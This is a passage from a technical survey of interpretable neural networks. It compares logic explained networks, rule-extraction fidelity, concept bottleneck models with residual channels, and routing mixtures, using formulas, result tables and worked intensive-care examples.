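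This gap is easy to close when few concepts survive. Three concepts have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, so a builder can test the network on all of them rather than only those found in patients. In a μ network, the builder can ignore the dropped concepts because pruning disconnects them. In an entropy network, a faint signal from the dropped concepts still gets through, so the builder has to choose values for them too. With either network, it helps to mark the clauses that no real case supports, since training never corrected the network's answers there.

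On malware data, the gap between the rule and the network grew with the number of concepts. Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Logically Explainable Malware Detection*, trained LENs to separate malicious from harmless Windows files using yes/no features, such as whether a file has a digital signature. They extracted rules from 25,000 files, keeping a quarter of them for testing. With 5 features, a rule that joined the most frequent rows gave the same answer as the network every time. With 25 features, it agreed with the network on 93% of files and had 42,175 terms. The agreement probably dropped because more features allow more combinations, so more of the test files had combinations missing from the rule. Rounding cannot explain the drop, because the features were already yes or no.

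### Four measures of a rule

Rule accuracy is the share of unseen cases for which the rule gives the true class, though Barbiero and colleagues report an average F1 score under that name. Fidelity compares the rule $r$ with the network $f$ instead of with the truth:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_n)=f(x_n)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. Complexity is the number of terms in the rule once it is in DNF, a rough stand-in for how hard it is to understand. Consistency looks only at which concepts recur across training runs, so "old and ventilated" and "old or not ventilated" would count as consistent with each other even though they disagree about most patients.

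Fidelity can be high while accuracy is low. Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 patients correctly, and its rule gives the same answer as the network for 950 of them. With two classes, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. If the network is right for 30 of the 50 disputed patients and the rule for 20, the rule is correct for $600-30+20=590$ patients. Its fidelity is 95% and its accuracy 59%. In general, the two accuracies cannot differ by more than the share of disagreements:

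$$|A_{\text{rule}}-A_{\text{network}}|\le 1-\text{fidelity}.$$

A faithful rule is therefore about as accurate as its network. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case. One variant of its network named the right bird species 0.5% of the time, the same as guessing among 200 species, yet its rules scored 99.1% for fidelity.

Fidelity can also be misleadingly high when one answer is rare. If a network flags 5% of patients, a rule that flags nobody has 95% fidelity. Ragno and colleagues guard against this by defining fidelity as the F1 score of the rule's answers against the network's. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Ciravegna and colleagues, who report how often the rule and the network agree. Reporting agreement separately for flagged and unflagged patients avoids the ambiguity.

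Neither version describes a complete two-channel model. A rule can match the rule channel perfectly even when the black-box channel determines the output in most cases. A different quantity, the sidechannel independence score, measures this.

### How well the rules matched in 2021

Ciravegna and colleagues measured an imperfect match between the rules of a network that is interpretable by design and its predictions, although they write that the match is perfect. The table gives the fidelity (%) of each network's rules on held-out cases. In the second row, the LEN imitates a black box that predicts survival in MIMIC-II, and fidelity is the agreement between the rule and the black box.

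| | ψ network | ReLU network | μ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II, LEN alone | 51.6 | 75.6 | 88.4 |
| MIMIC-II, imitating a black box | 55.7 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| V-Dem | 69.7 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| MNIST even/odd | 65.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| CUB | 77.3 | 89.3 | 95.2 |

The 88.4% for imitation is hard to trust. The μ network's fidelity, rule accuracy, rule length and consistency in that experiment are identical to its figures from the ordinary MIMIC-II experiment, even though the example rules differ. The 88.4% would also make the rule a much better copy of the black box than the μ network it came from, which matched the black box for only 79.4% of patients. That is arithmetically possible, but a copying error in the tables seems more likely.

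The best dependable result is therefore the ReLU network's 74%. For about one patient in four, the rule predicts a different outcome from the black box, so it cannot be the reason for the black box's prediction. A hospital that uses imitation could at least compare the two predictions for each patient and withhold the rule when they differ.

### What rounding loses

Rounding can put cases with contradictory answers in the same row of the truth table. Suppose the network flags a patient who scores 0.95 for both "old" and "ventilated", but not one who scores 0.55 for both. Ciravegna and colleagues' procedure writes a clause whenever at least one case in a row has a positive answer, so the rule flags both patients unless the clause is rare enough to drop.

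Ragno and colleagues built an artificial task that isolates the problem. Each case has five numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and it belongs to the class if

$$x_1>0.5\ \text{ and }\ (x_2>0.2\ \text{ or }\ x_3>0.7).$$

Every type of LEN gave "$x_1>0.5$" as its best rule, and no rule with all its cut points at 0.5 can do better. Half the cases have $x_1>0.5$, and of those, $0.2\times0.7=14\%$ fail both of the other conditions, so the rule is wrong for 7% of all cases. The rules from the μ and ReLU networks scored 92.5% and 93.1%, almost exactly at this 93% limit, while the networks themselves reached 98.4% and 99.1%. The networks had learned the other two cut points, but the extraction procedure could not express them.

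### Choosing clauses by precision

Even when rounding does no harm, the method has to select among the clauses, because a rule with 42,175 terms is too long to be useful. The standard LEN method ranks clauses by their individual accuracy and adds a clause only if it improves the whole rule on validation data. Anthony and colleagues argue that this ranking favours clauses that catch many cases over clauses that raise few false alarms.

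An invented example shows why that matters. Among 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, clause A flags 400 malicious and 100 harmless ones, so it classifies 800 files correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Clause B flags 200 malicious files and no harmless ones, for an accuracy of 70%. Accuracy ranks A first. However, the clauses will be joined by "or", so another clause can catch the malicious files that B misses, but none can remove A's 100 false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, ranks B first, at 100% against 80%.

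The Tailored-LEN method keeps only clauses whose precision exceeds a threshold, which starts at the network's own precision. The method lowers the threshold in small steps as long as the joined rule's validation accuracy improves, then returns to the starting value and raises it in the same way. Because each search stops at the first step that brings no improvement, it can miss a better threshold further on.

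The tailored rules matched the network more often than the standard ones at every size tested. With 5 features, fidelity was 86% against 81%, and with 25 features it was 84% against 73%. The paper also describes the tailored rules as less complex, but its chart appears to show the reverse for all but the smallest feature set. At 25 features, the tailored rule has 225 terms and the standard rule has 20. The gain in fidelity doesn't justify the extra length if a person has to read the whole rule, though it may for an analyst who reads only the clause that flagged a particular file. A security expert who reviewed some of these clauses found them all plausible. One was "has a high-entropy section and no signature", which the expert read as a sign of packed malware.

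### Reading the rule from the weights

Ragno and colleagues avoid the truth table altogether. Their transparent explainable logic layer (TELL) computes a weighted sum in which no weight may be negative:

$$y=\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j c_j+b\Big),\qquad w_j\ge 0 .$$

The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the weights of the concepts that are present add up to more than $-b$. Since no weight is negative, adding a concept can never switch the output off. The rule therefore lists the minimal sets of concepts whose combined weights pass this threshold, with "and" inside each set and "or" between sets. To allow conditions such as "not ventilated", the layer also receives $1-c_j$ for each concept.

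In the invented unit, the weights are 1 for old, 2 for ventilated and 1 for low blood pressure, with $b=-2.5$, so the weights of the features present must sum to more than 2.5. Old and ventilated sum to 3, as do ventilated and low blood pressure, but old and low blood pressure sum to 2. The rule is therefore "(old and ventilated) or (ventilated and low blood pressure)". Reading it from the weights requires no patient data, so a missing patient type cannot remove a clause when the rule is read out.

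The layer matches the rule exactly only for yes/no inputs. A patient with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 gets a sum of $0.6+1.2+0.4=2.2$, so the layer does not flag them, although the rule would if the scores were rounded to 1, 1 and 0. TELL therefore first passes each input through a steep S-shaped function whose cut point it learns, much as Perreault and colleagues do, and an entropy term in the loss pushes the results towards 0 or 1. On the artificial task, its best run recovered the true rule almost exactly, with cut points of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70.

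Ragno and colleagues ran each method 15 times on the four LEN benchmarks. Each cell gives network accuracy and fidelity (%), with fidelity measured as an F1 score.

| | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST even/odd | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | 79.3 / 96.2 | 92.5 / 97.6 | 99.9 / 99.98 | 92.4 / 98.0 |
| μ network | 79.2 / 91.2 | 91.8 / 97.5 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 92.7 / 94.8 |
| ReLU network | 79.1 / 75.3 | 92.9 / 85.5 | 99.9 / 93.7 | 92.4 / 97.5 |
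| Entropy network | 78.9 / 71.5 | 90.3 / 87.4 | 99.8 / 41.0 | 92.6 / 97.6 |

TELL has the highest fidelity in every column and loses almost no accuracy, though its lead over the μ network is small on V-Dem and the digits. Its fidelity falls short of 100% because it trains a separate yes/no output for each class, so the rules for two classes can both hold for the same case. Each output taken alone has 100% fidelity. The entropy network's 41% on the digits is surprising given the 99.6% rule accuracy that Barbiero and colleagues reported for the same task. The standard error of 8 points suggests that extraction failed badly in some runs and worked in others, so a builder who uses an entropy network should check the rule after every retraining.

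TELL's search for sufficient sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case, but pruning small weights keeps it manageable. With 768 inputs from an image network, extraction took about a minute, compared with 15 seconds for a μ network. TELL was less accurate than the μ network (82.3% against 84.8%), but its rules were much more faithful (95% against 76%). A single TELL layer is a linear formula with a cut-off, so it cannot express XOR. Stacked layers can, but the intermediate ones must output values close to 0 or 1 to avoid the rounding errors of the ψ network.

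### Making rounding harmless

Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, remove the loss by changing the arithmetic of "and" and "or". Many rule networks compute "and" by multiplying scores. Scores of 0.6 and 0.8 both round to "yes", but their product, 0.48, rounds to "no". Bizzaro and Daniele instead use Gödel logic, which takes the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and $1-x$ for "not". The minimum of two scores exceeds 0.5 exactly when both do, and the maximum exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one does. Rounding the scores at the start therefore gives the same answer as rounding the result at the end, however deeply the formula nests these operations.

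To learn a rule, the system chooses among candidate parts. Each option in a choice such as [old, low blood pressure] has a weight, and the network shifts these weights so that exactly one is above 0.5. The network therefore corresponds to a definite rule at any point in training. Minimum and maximum pass a training signal to only one input at a time, and training can easily get stuck, so the method adds random noise to the weights to get it unstuck.

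On twelve tabular data sets, rounding lowered the average F1 score of the multilayer logical perceptron, a rival network that multiplies, from 0.87 to 0.84. On a chess data set, its score fell from 0.83 to 0.74. The Gödel network, which loses no accuracy to rounding, averaged 0.85, and an ordinary neural network averaged 0.89. The Gödel network did worse mainly on tasks with many classes, scoring 0.69 on the chess data, which have 18 classes, and 0.77 on a letter task with 26.

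In a harder test, the system had to learn the winning lines of tic-tac-toe from pictures of digits standing in for X, O and blank. The only labels were "X won" and "X did not win". The better of the system's two versions outperformed all competing methods on average and found a completely correct formula in 4 of 30 runs. Exact extraction guarantees only that the rule matches what the network learned, which can still be wrong.

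The guarantee that rounding the inputs never changes the answer also means that the network's yes/no answer cannot depend on whether a concept scored 0.55 or 0.95. Bizzaro and Daniele make the network agree with its rule by giving up that information, which seems reasonable when the concepts are truly yes or no, but less so when they are matters of degree.

### Testing the rule as a model

Another option is to accept that the rule is an approximation and evaluate it as a classifier in its own right. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) train a neural network on medical records, fit a decision tree to its predictions, and turn each path through the tree into a rule. They then compile the rules into a second network that uses only them, and test that network. They also separate two steps that papers tend to conflate. Fitting the tree only approximates the original network,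 while converting the tree into rules is exact, so fidelity has to be measured when the tree is fitted.

On 569 breast-cancer cases, the original network was 94% accurate and the full set of 14 rules was 89% accurate. Alsowail and colleagues then removed rules one, two or three at a time, recompiling and retesting each time. Removing one particular rule cut accuracy to 36%, while removing a certain group of three raised it to 92%. A final set of four rules also reached 92%. On a diabetes data set, accuracy was 77% for the network, 72% for all 31 rules and 73% for a final set of eight.

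Retesting like this shows which rules the predictions depend on, which a list of clauses cannot show. The ablation tests required 469 compiled models, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the size of the rule set. The gain from pruning is less certain than the ranking. The paper mentions a training set and a test set but no validation set, so the researchers may have selected the rules on the same patients they used to score them. In a data set this small, three percentage points may amount to only a few patients.

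### Proving that a rule is sufficient

All these tests rely on samples. A proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, define a logical explanation of class $c$ as a condition $\varphi$ that at least one input satisfies and for which

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \varphi(x)\Rightarrow \kappa(x)=c,$$

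where $\kappa(x)$ is the class the network assigns to $x$. For the rule "old and ventilated", this means that no combination of scores with both concepts above 0.5 may lead the network to withhold the flag. A patient scoring 0.55 on both who goes unflagged is a counterexample and disproves the rule.

Their method starts from one case, which the network assigns to class $c$. It writes the whole network as a set of equations and inequalities, then adds the case's exact input values and the requirement that the answer is *not* $c$. These statements contradict each other, and a logic solver can prove it. The proof rarely uses every detail of the case, so a technique called Craig interpolation can extract from the proof a weaker condition on the inputs that still produces the contradiction. The network must therefore assign every case that meets this condition to $c$. The condition can relate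 several inputs to one another, for example by bounding a weighted sum of them, whereas many earlier methods could only give a separate range for each input.

Proofs for deep networks take a lot of computation because each ReLU neuron can be on or off, and the solver may have to consider both. Kolárik and colleagues fix some neurons in their state for the starting case and add those states to the final condition, which keeps the result valid for the original network. To choose which neurons to leave free, they change the input slightly until the network's answer flips, and pick the neurons that switched on or off along the way. They also have the solver try the starting case's states first, which sped up the computation by orders of magnitude. They tested networks with up to 14 layers on images and medical records, and obtained explanations for deep networks that earlier logic-based methods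 could not handle.

The resulting conditions are so large and complex that people need visualisations or other tools to understand them. Each one covers only a region around one starting case, so it is not a rule for the whole class. The proof is about the network's answer, not the patient's actual risk. For a LEN, the definition may be more useful than the full method. A rule channel with a handful of concepts is far smaller than an image network with 3,072 inputs, so a builder could extract short clauses from the truth table and use a solver to prove each one or find a counterexample.

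## Adding the black box's output to the rule's

An aggregation function turns the outputs of the two channels into one prediction. The simplest one is a sum:

$$s=s_{\text{rule}}(c)+s_{\text{box}}(x),\qquad p=\sigma(s).$$

The rule's score depends only on the concept scores $c$, the black box's score depends on the raw input $x$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns their sum into a probability. A LEN outputs a probability $p$ instead of a score, so a builder first converts $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With several classes, each class gets its own sum, and a softmax replaces the sigmoid.

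Suppose the rule channel gives the old, ventilated patient from the running example a probability of 0.88, which is a score of +2.0.

| Black-box score | Total | Probability of high risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rule alone) | +2.0 | 0.88 | High risk |
| −1.5 | +0.5 | 0.62 | High risk |
| −3.1 | −1.1 | 0.25 | Low risk |

The prediction changes from high risk to low risk once the black-box score drops below −2.0. The displayed rule is the same in all three rows because the patient is still ventilated and old. In the last row, a doctor who sees only the rule would see a reason for high risk next to a prediction of low risk. An interface for such a model should therefore show both scores.

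In the invented unit, that flip would also be a mistake, since every patient the rule flags is at high risk. The black box is needed for the other 700 patients, 70 of whom have the X-ray sign. If the rule channel gives all 700 their average risk of 10%, each starts from a score of $\log(0.1/0.9)\approx-2.2$. The black box then has to add more than 2.2 for the 70 and very little for anyone else. Summing the two outputs doesn't restrict the black box to these additions, so its behavior depends heavily on how the builder trains the two parts.

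### Fitting the concept part first

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* fits the two parts one after the other. The method starts from a trained image network and uses its embedding $f(x)$, the list of numbers the network computes just before its final answer.

1. For each concept, take 50 pictures that show it and 50 that do not, and train a linear classifier to separate their embeddings. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept vector $v_i$.
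2. Score the concept in a new picture by how far the embedding extends in that direction, $c_i=f(x)\cdot v_i/\lVert v_i\rVert^2$. Unlike the concept scores of a LEN, these can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.
3. Fit a linear classifier $g$ from the concept scores to the classes, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Then freeze it.
4. Fit a second linear classifier $r$, the residual, directly on the embedding, by minimising the loss of the sum over $r$ alone:

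$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(g(c)+r(f(x)),\,y\big)\big].$$

The hybrid version, PCBM-h, uses all four steps. Its rule channel is a linear formula, which a LEN can replace. Because the residual is added last, removing it leaves exactly the model from step 3.

The researchers tested the method on images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), scenes in which certain objects tend to appear together (COCO-Stuff), birds (CUB), and skin lesions (HAM10000 and ISIC). The figures are averages over ten runs, multiplied by 100.

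| Data set | Measure | Original network | Concept part alone | With the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff | Mean average precision | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CUB | Accuracy | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000 | Area under the ROC curve | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC | Area under the ROC curve | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

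The residual helped most where the concepts were least adequate. On CIFAR-100, the concept part had to separate 100 fine-grained classes using 170 general visual concepts such as "stripes" and "snow". The residual added 16 points there, so it must have changed at least 16% of the predictions. The researchers also tried 527 concepts from a public knowledge graph, using CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, to turn each concept's name into a vector. With these, the concept part alone reached 60.0% and the hybrid 69.1%, so the residual's contribution shrank to 9 points. The gain on ISIC is less certain because the hybrid's standard error there was 5.6 points.

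The recovered accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts matter. Every step after the embedding is linear, so the total score for a class is

$$\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\,v_i+w_r\Big)\cdot f(x)+\text{constant},$$

where $w_i$ are the concept weights and $w_r$ the residual's weights. This is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding. On both CIFAR data sets, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original network" in the comparison was also a linear classifier on the embedding. The hybrid could have matched it with any concepts at all, since $w_r$ can supply whatever is missing and cancel whatever is wrong.

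*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers a check that builders can use. They replace the concept vectors with frozen random ones, retrain the classifier and compare its accuracy with the original's. If the random vectors do as well, accuracy cannot show that the real concepts are faithful.

The same algebra affects how to read the weights. If the concept vectors are at right angles, adding $v_i$ to the embedding raises concept $i$ by 1 and changes the class score by $w_i+w_r\cdot v_i$. A display might show a weight of +1.2 for "ventilated" while the residual contributes −1.5 along the same direction, for a net effect of −0.3. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* acknowledges that adding the residual leaves the displayed weights unchanged but may change a concept's net effect.

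On the two CIFAR data sets, the researchers checked when the residual overrode the concept part. The hybrid mostly kept the concept part's answer when the concept part was confident and changed it when the concept part was unsure. They report that every changed prediction had been wrong. The method does not guarantee this, because the loss in step 4 lets the residual make one correct answer wrong if that improves others. The researchers warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

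They also tested whether editing the concept part still changes the hybrid's behaviour. In one of ten scenarios, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while the test pictures contained a cat instead. The researchers set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Edits like this raised average accuracy across the ten scenarios by 9.3 points for the concept part alone and 5.8 points for the hybrid. The hybrid probably gained less because the residual still carried information about the dog. The difference was not consistent, since the concept part gained more in six scenarios, the hybrid gained more in three, and they tied in one.

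In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points. Those models used the concepts derived from text, which may have left less for the residual to add.

### Training both parts together

Freezing matters because the sum does not determine how much each part contributes. For any function $h$ of the concepts that the black box can also compute,

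$$(s_{\text{rule}}+h)+(s_{\text{box}}-h)=s_{\text{rule}}+s_{\text{box}}.$$

A loss that depends only on the total is the same for all these splits. The split that joint training reaches therefore depends on which part learns faster. For a yes/no class, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to either score is $p-y$, so both parts receive the same error signal. Suppose the black box learns to detect breathing tubes early in training and raises a high-risk patient's probability from 0.5 to 0.95. The error signal shrinks from −0.5 to −0.05, so the rule's weight for "ventilated" barely changes after that.

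Fitting the rule first also makes its weights include the effects of other factors that correlate with its concepts. If patients with low blood pressure have the X-ray sign more often, a rule fitted alone gives low blood pressure too much weight, and freezing the rule preserves the error. That is acceptable if the rule is meant to explain as many predictions as possible, but not if someone wants to read the weights as medical effects.

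Builders can also lose the protection of freezing by accident. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes the post-hoc model with a residual as a single linear layer that takes both the concept scores and the embedding as input. At prediction time, this layer computes the same kind of sum as PCBM-h. But a builder who trains all its weights at once is training the two parts jointly, which is not the original procedure.

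Marcou and colleagues found that joint training can produce a model that barely uses its concepts. Their model passes the concepts and a set of unnamed yes/no variables to one linear layer, which again amounts to adding two scores. On the bird photographs, they kept only 22 of the 112 concepts and measured accuracy while replacing predicted concepts with their true values (concept intervention). With 20 unnamed variables, accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts. With 500, it hardly changed, because the linear layer had learned to classify the birds without the concepts, even though the model predicted them about as well as before.

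Their remedy keeps joint training but adds a second loss, the classification error that remains when every concept has its true value. With this loss, the model responded to corrections at both sizes, and its accuracy did not fall. The first two columns below show accuracy (%) on the two reduced data sets before any corrections.

| | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only (stochastic bottleneck) | 49.0 | 68.4 |
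| With unnamed variables, ordinary loss | 64.4 | 91.9 |
| With unnamed variables, added loss | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Black box | 64.8 | 92.5 |

Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy from 68.2% to more than 90%. Part of that rise comes from the cleaned labels, which make each correction informative about the species. A linear classifier given only the 22 true values predicts the right species 84.9% of the time.

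The model also addresses the breathing-tube problem, in which a nurse corrects a concept but the black box does not respond. It treats the scores behind the concepts and the unnamed variables as jointly normally distributed. For one concept and one unnamed variable, correcting the concept's score from $\mu_c$ to $z_c$ moves the other variable's expected score from $\mu_r$ to

$$\mu_r+\frac{\Sigma_{rc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,(z_c-\mu_c),$$

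where $\Sigma_{rc}$ is their covariance and $\Sigma_{cc}$ the concept's variance. Suppose an unnamed variable detects the tube and has a score of 2.0, the covariance is 0.8 and the variance is 1. If a nurse's correction lowers the score for "ventilated" from 1.4 to −2.9, the tube variable falls by about 3.4, to −1.4, and now counts against a tube.

This works only if the model has learned a large enough covariance between the variables for the individual patient. Marcou and colleagues point out that two variables can rise and fall together across patients while their covariance for a single patient stays small, so that correcting one barely changes the other.

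### Letting a neural network mix the two inputs

In a concept residual model, as Debot and Marra describe it, one network predicts the concept scores $\hat c$, another produces an unnamed embedding $\hat z$, and a third maps both to the class:

$$p(y\mid x)=F(\hat c,\hat z).$$

If the outputs are added, "old" contributes the same amount to the score whatever the X-ray shows. The third network doesn't have this restriction. It could compute $\hat z\,(2\,\text{old}-1)$, so that being old raises the risk when $\hat z=1$ and lowers it when $\hat z=-1$. It has no separate rule over the concepts to read, and cutting off the embedding still leaves a neural network.

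Debot and Marra distinguish between whether a prediction uses only readable inputs and whether a readable function produces it. For example, a linear layer is a readable function even when it relies entirely on one unnamed neuron that encodes the answer, which is not a readable input. A neural network can use only the concepts, which are readable, and still combine them in a way that people can't read.

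By this standard, the concept residual model has one advantage over a model with a linear concept part. Its third network can learn patterns such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present" from the concepts, while a linear part would leave such patterns to the black box. A LEN used as the rule channel can also learn them, and its output can still be added to the black box's.

### Switching off the black box during training

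*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps both the sum and joint training, but regularly disables the black-box channel. Its model, CREAM, splits the output of a frozen image network into a concept part and a side-channel. An expert specifies which concepts may affect each other and which may affect each class, and the model blocks all other connections. The side-channel is reduced to one number $z_j$ per class. With the usual single-layer classifier, the score for class $j$ is

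$$s_j=\sum_{i\in \mathrm{Pa}(j)}w_{ij}\,c_i+v_j z_j+b_j,$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(j)$ contains the concepts the expert has linked to that class.

During training, the whole side-channel drops out with probability $q$. On average, the model therefore minimises

$$(1-q)\,L(c,z)+q\,L(c,0),$$

plus a separate loss for predicting the concepts. The second term trains the concept part to classify as well as it can alone. With $q=0$ this is ordinary joint training, and as $q$ approaches 1 the concept part learns almost as if the side-channel did not exist. A user can also switch off the side-channel after training and get predictions from a concept part that has practised working without it.

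CREAM's accuracy was close to a black box's on all four tasks. On clothing pictures, CREAM scored 92.4% and the black box 92.7%, with both the incomplete and the complete concept sets. CREAM scored 72.9% against 74.9% on the birds, and 80.0% against 78.1% on detecting smiles. Its lead on smiles is smaller than its standard deviation of 3.1 points.

On the incomplete clothing task, the side-channel adds about 35 points to CREAM's accuracy. The concepts sort ten equally common classes into six groups. One group contains T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, another contains sandals, trainers and ankle boots, and the other four contain one class each. A model using only the concepts, even perfect ones, can get just one class per group right, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. CREAM reached 57.4% without the side-channel.

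The paper nevertheless describes CREAM as relying mainly on concepts, based on a measure it calls concept channel importance:

$$\text{CCI}=\frac{\phi_c}{\phi_c+\phi_y}.$$

Here $\phi_c$ and $\phi_y$ measure how much the concepts and the side-channel improve prediction, averaged over the two orders in which one can add them. The researchers require the importance of the concepts to be above 0.5, but a large share of predictions can still depend on the side-channel when this requirement is met. Suppose we use accuracy in place of the loss, and guessing gives 10%, the concepts alone 60%, the side-channel alone 40%, and both together 92%. The concepts add 50 points if they come first and 52 if they come second, an average of 51. The side-channel adds 31 on average, so the importance of the concepts is $51/82\approx0.62$. Removing the side-channel would still lower accuracy by 32 points. This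 is why the sidechannel independence score counts changed predictions instead.

Concept importance rose with the dropout rate. Rates close to 1 reduced accuracy slightly when the concepts were complete and left it at the black box's level when they were incomplete. A high rate therefore seems a sensible starting point.

Another risk is that a builder who watches only the final accuracy could miss a faulty expert graph. In the bird results, CREAM predicted the concepts correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a rival that learns the links between concepts from data. The researchers attribute such drops to expert knowledge that does not match the true dependencies, but the side-channel still kept species accuracy competitive.

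### Language models with a concept part and a residual

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model with eight billion parameters, uses the same additive design. It splits its internal representation into three parts: about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learned on its own, and a residual for everything else. The concepts feed into the scores for possible output tokens through a linear path, so one can break each prediction down exactly into contributions and edit the contribution of a single concept.

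Guide Labs found that the concept module supplied over 84% of the contribution to token scores on held-out text. That figure includes both labelled concepts and discovered ones, which nobody chose in advance, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction rests on concepts whose meaning people fixed.

The concepts' share of the score is also different from the share of decisions they determine. Suppose one token gets 5.0 points from the concepts and 0.2 from the residual, while another gets 4.9 and 1.0. The concepts supply 89% of all the points, but the second token wins by 5.9 to 5.2 because of the residual.

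Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs reports that this had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which suggests that the model makes little use of the residual on those tasks. Measuring how far the model depends on the labelled concepts would require removing the discovered concepts as well.

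## Sending each case to the rule or to the black box

A sum lets the black box influence every prediction. Routing confines that influence to some of the cases: a selector gives each case wholly to one channel, and that channel alone decides. Coverage $C$ is the share of cases that the rule channel decides, so overall accuracy is

$$A = C\,A_{\text{rule}} + (1-C)\,A_{\text{box}},$$

where each accuracy counts only the cases that the channel receives. Suppose a selector sends 800 of 1,000 cases to a rule that gets 92% of them right, and 200 to a black box that gets 75% right. The rule is correct for 736 cases and the black box for 150, which makes 886 in all, or 88.6% accuracy at 80% coverage.

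The black box receives the cases that the rule handles badly, so its 75% accuracy doesn't show that it is the weaker model. To measure how much accuracy is lost by routing, a builder has to run the black box on the other 800 cases too. If it gets 94% of those right, it would have scored 90.2% on its own, and routing lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. If it gets 92% right, routing provides readable decisions for four cases in five with no loss of accuracy.

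In the invented intensive-care unit, the rule "ventilated and (old or low blood pressure)" is right about all 300 patients it flags. If the other 700 go to a black box that misclassifies 20 of them, the system is 98% accurate at 30% coverage. Raising coverage requires a rule for low risk. If 500 of the 700 are not ventilated, the rule "not ventilated, so low risk" raises coverage to 80%, but it misses the 50 of them who have the X-ray sign. The black box would have made about 14 mistakes on those 500 patients, so accuracy drops to 94.4%.

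### Route, interpret, repeat

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, route cases among several LENs, each with an entropy layer. They start from a trained image classifier $f^0$ and, in each round, move some of its cases to a new LEN.

**Route.** In round $k$, a selector $\pi^k$ takes the concept scores $c$ and outputs the probability that this round's LEN, $g^k$, should handle the case. Once training is over, the LEN gets the case if the probability is at least 0.5. The selector and the LEN train together to minimise

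$$\frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j L_j}{\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \pi^k(c_j),\qquad\text{subject to } \zeta\ge\tau,$$

where $m$ is the number of training cases and $L_j$ is the LEN's loss on case $j$ multiplied by the probability that the case reaches it. Without the division by $\zeta$, the selector could lower the loss simply by sending the LEN fewer cases. Even with it, the selector could pick out a handful of very easy ones, which is why the coverage has to reach a target $\tau$. In practice, training adds a penalty of $\lambda\max(0,\tau-\zeta)^2$. On the bird photographs, $\tau$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 32 in every round, so a coverage of 0.15 would add 0.08 to the loss. A further loss, with equal weight, covers all cases regardless of the selector, because otherwise the LEN may settle on the wrong subset before it has learned anything useful.

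**Interpret.** The LEN learns mostly from the black box. Its loss puts a weight of 0.9 or 0.99 on matching the black box's outputs and the remainder on the true labels, so its rule tends to reproduce the black box's mistakes too. To write the rule for a single case, the method starts with the concepts that have the largest shares in the entropy layer, then adds more step by step until the LEN gives its original answer from those concepts alone.

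**Repeat.** The residual is the black box minus the rule:

$$r^k(x,c)=f^{k-1}(x)-g^k(c).$$

A new black box $f^k$ learns to approximate this residual on the cases that no LEN has taken, and the next round treats $f^k$ as the network to explain. Only the last layers change, so each round takes little compute. The rounds stop once the LENs cover at least 90% of cases or the residual's accuracy falls below 70%. Reaching that point took three to six LENs, depending on the data set.

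The subtraction needs care in a new implementation because it can change which class ranks first. Suppose the black box scores two classes 3.0 and 1.0, and the LEN scores them 2.5 and 0. The differences are 0.5 and 1.0, so the second class ranks first. This matters because $f^k$ classifies the uncovered cases without adding the LEN's scores back. Training $f^k$ on the labels of those cases would avoid the problem.

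### Accuracy by data set

Ghosh and colleagues compared the mixture with three single-LEN designs: a concept bottleneck model, a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), and PCBM-h, which adds a residual to PCBM. All three used the same LEN as the mixture in place of their usual classifier. The table shows accuracy (%) for birds and animals and area under the ROC curve (×100) for the medical images. The skin images have no concept labels of their own, so the researchers could not train an ordinary concept bottleneck model on them.

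| Data set (original network) | Black box | Bottleneck + LEN | PCBM + LEN | PCBM-h + LEN | Mixture, LENs only (coverage) | Mixture with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet) | 88 | 71 | 80 | 85 | 86 (90%) | 84 |
| Birds (transformer) | 92 | 88 | 89 | 91 | 91 (95%) | 90 |
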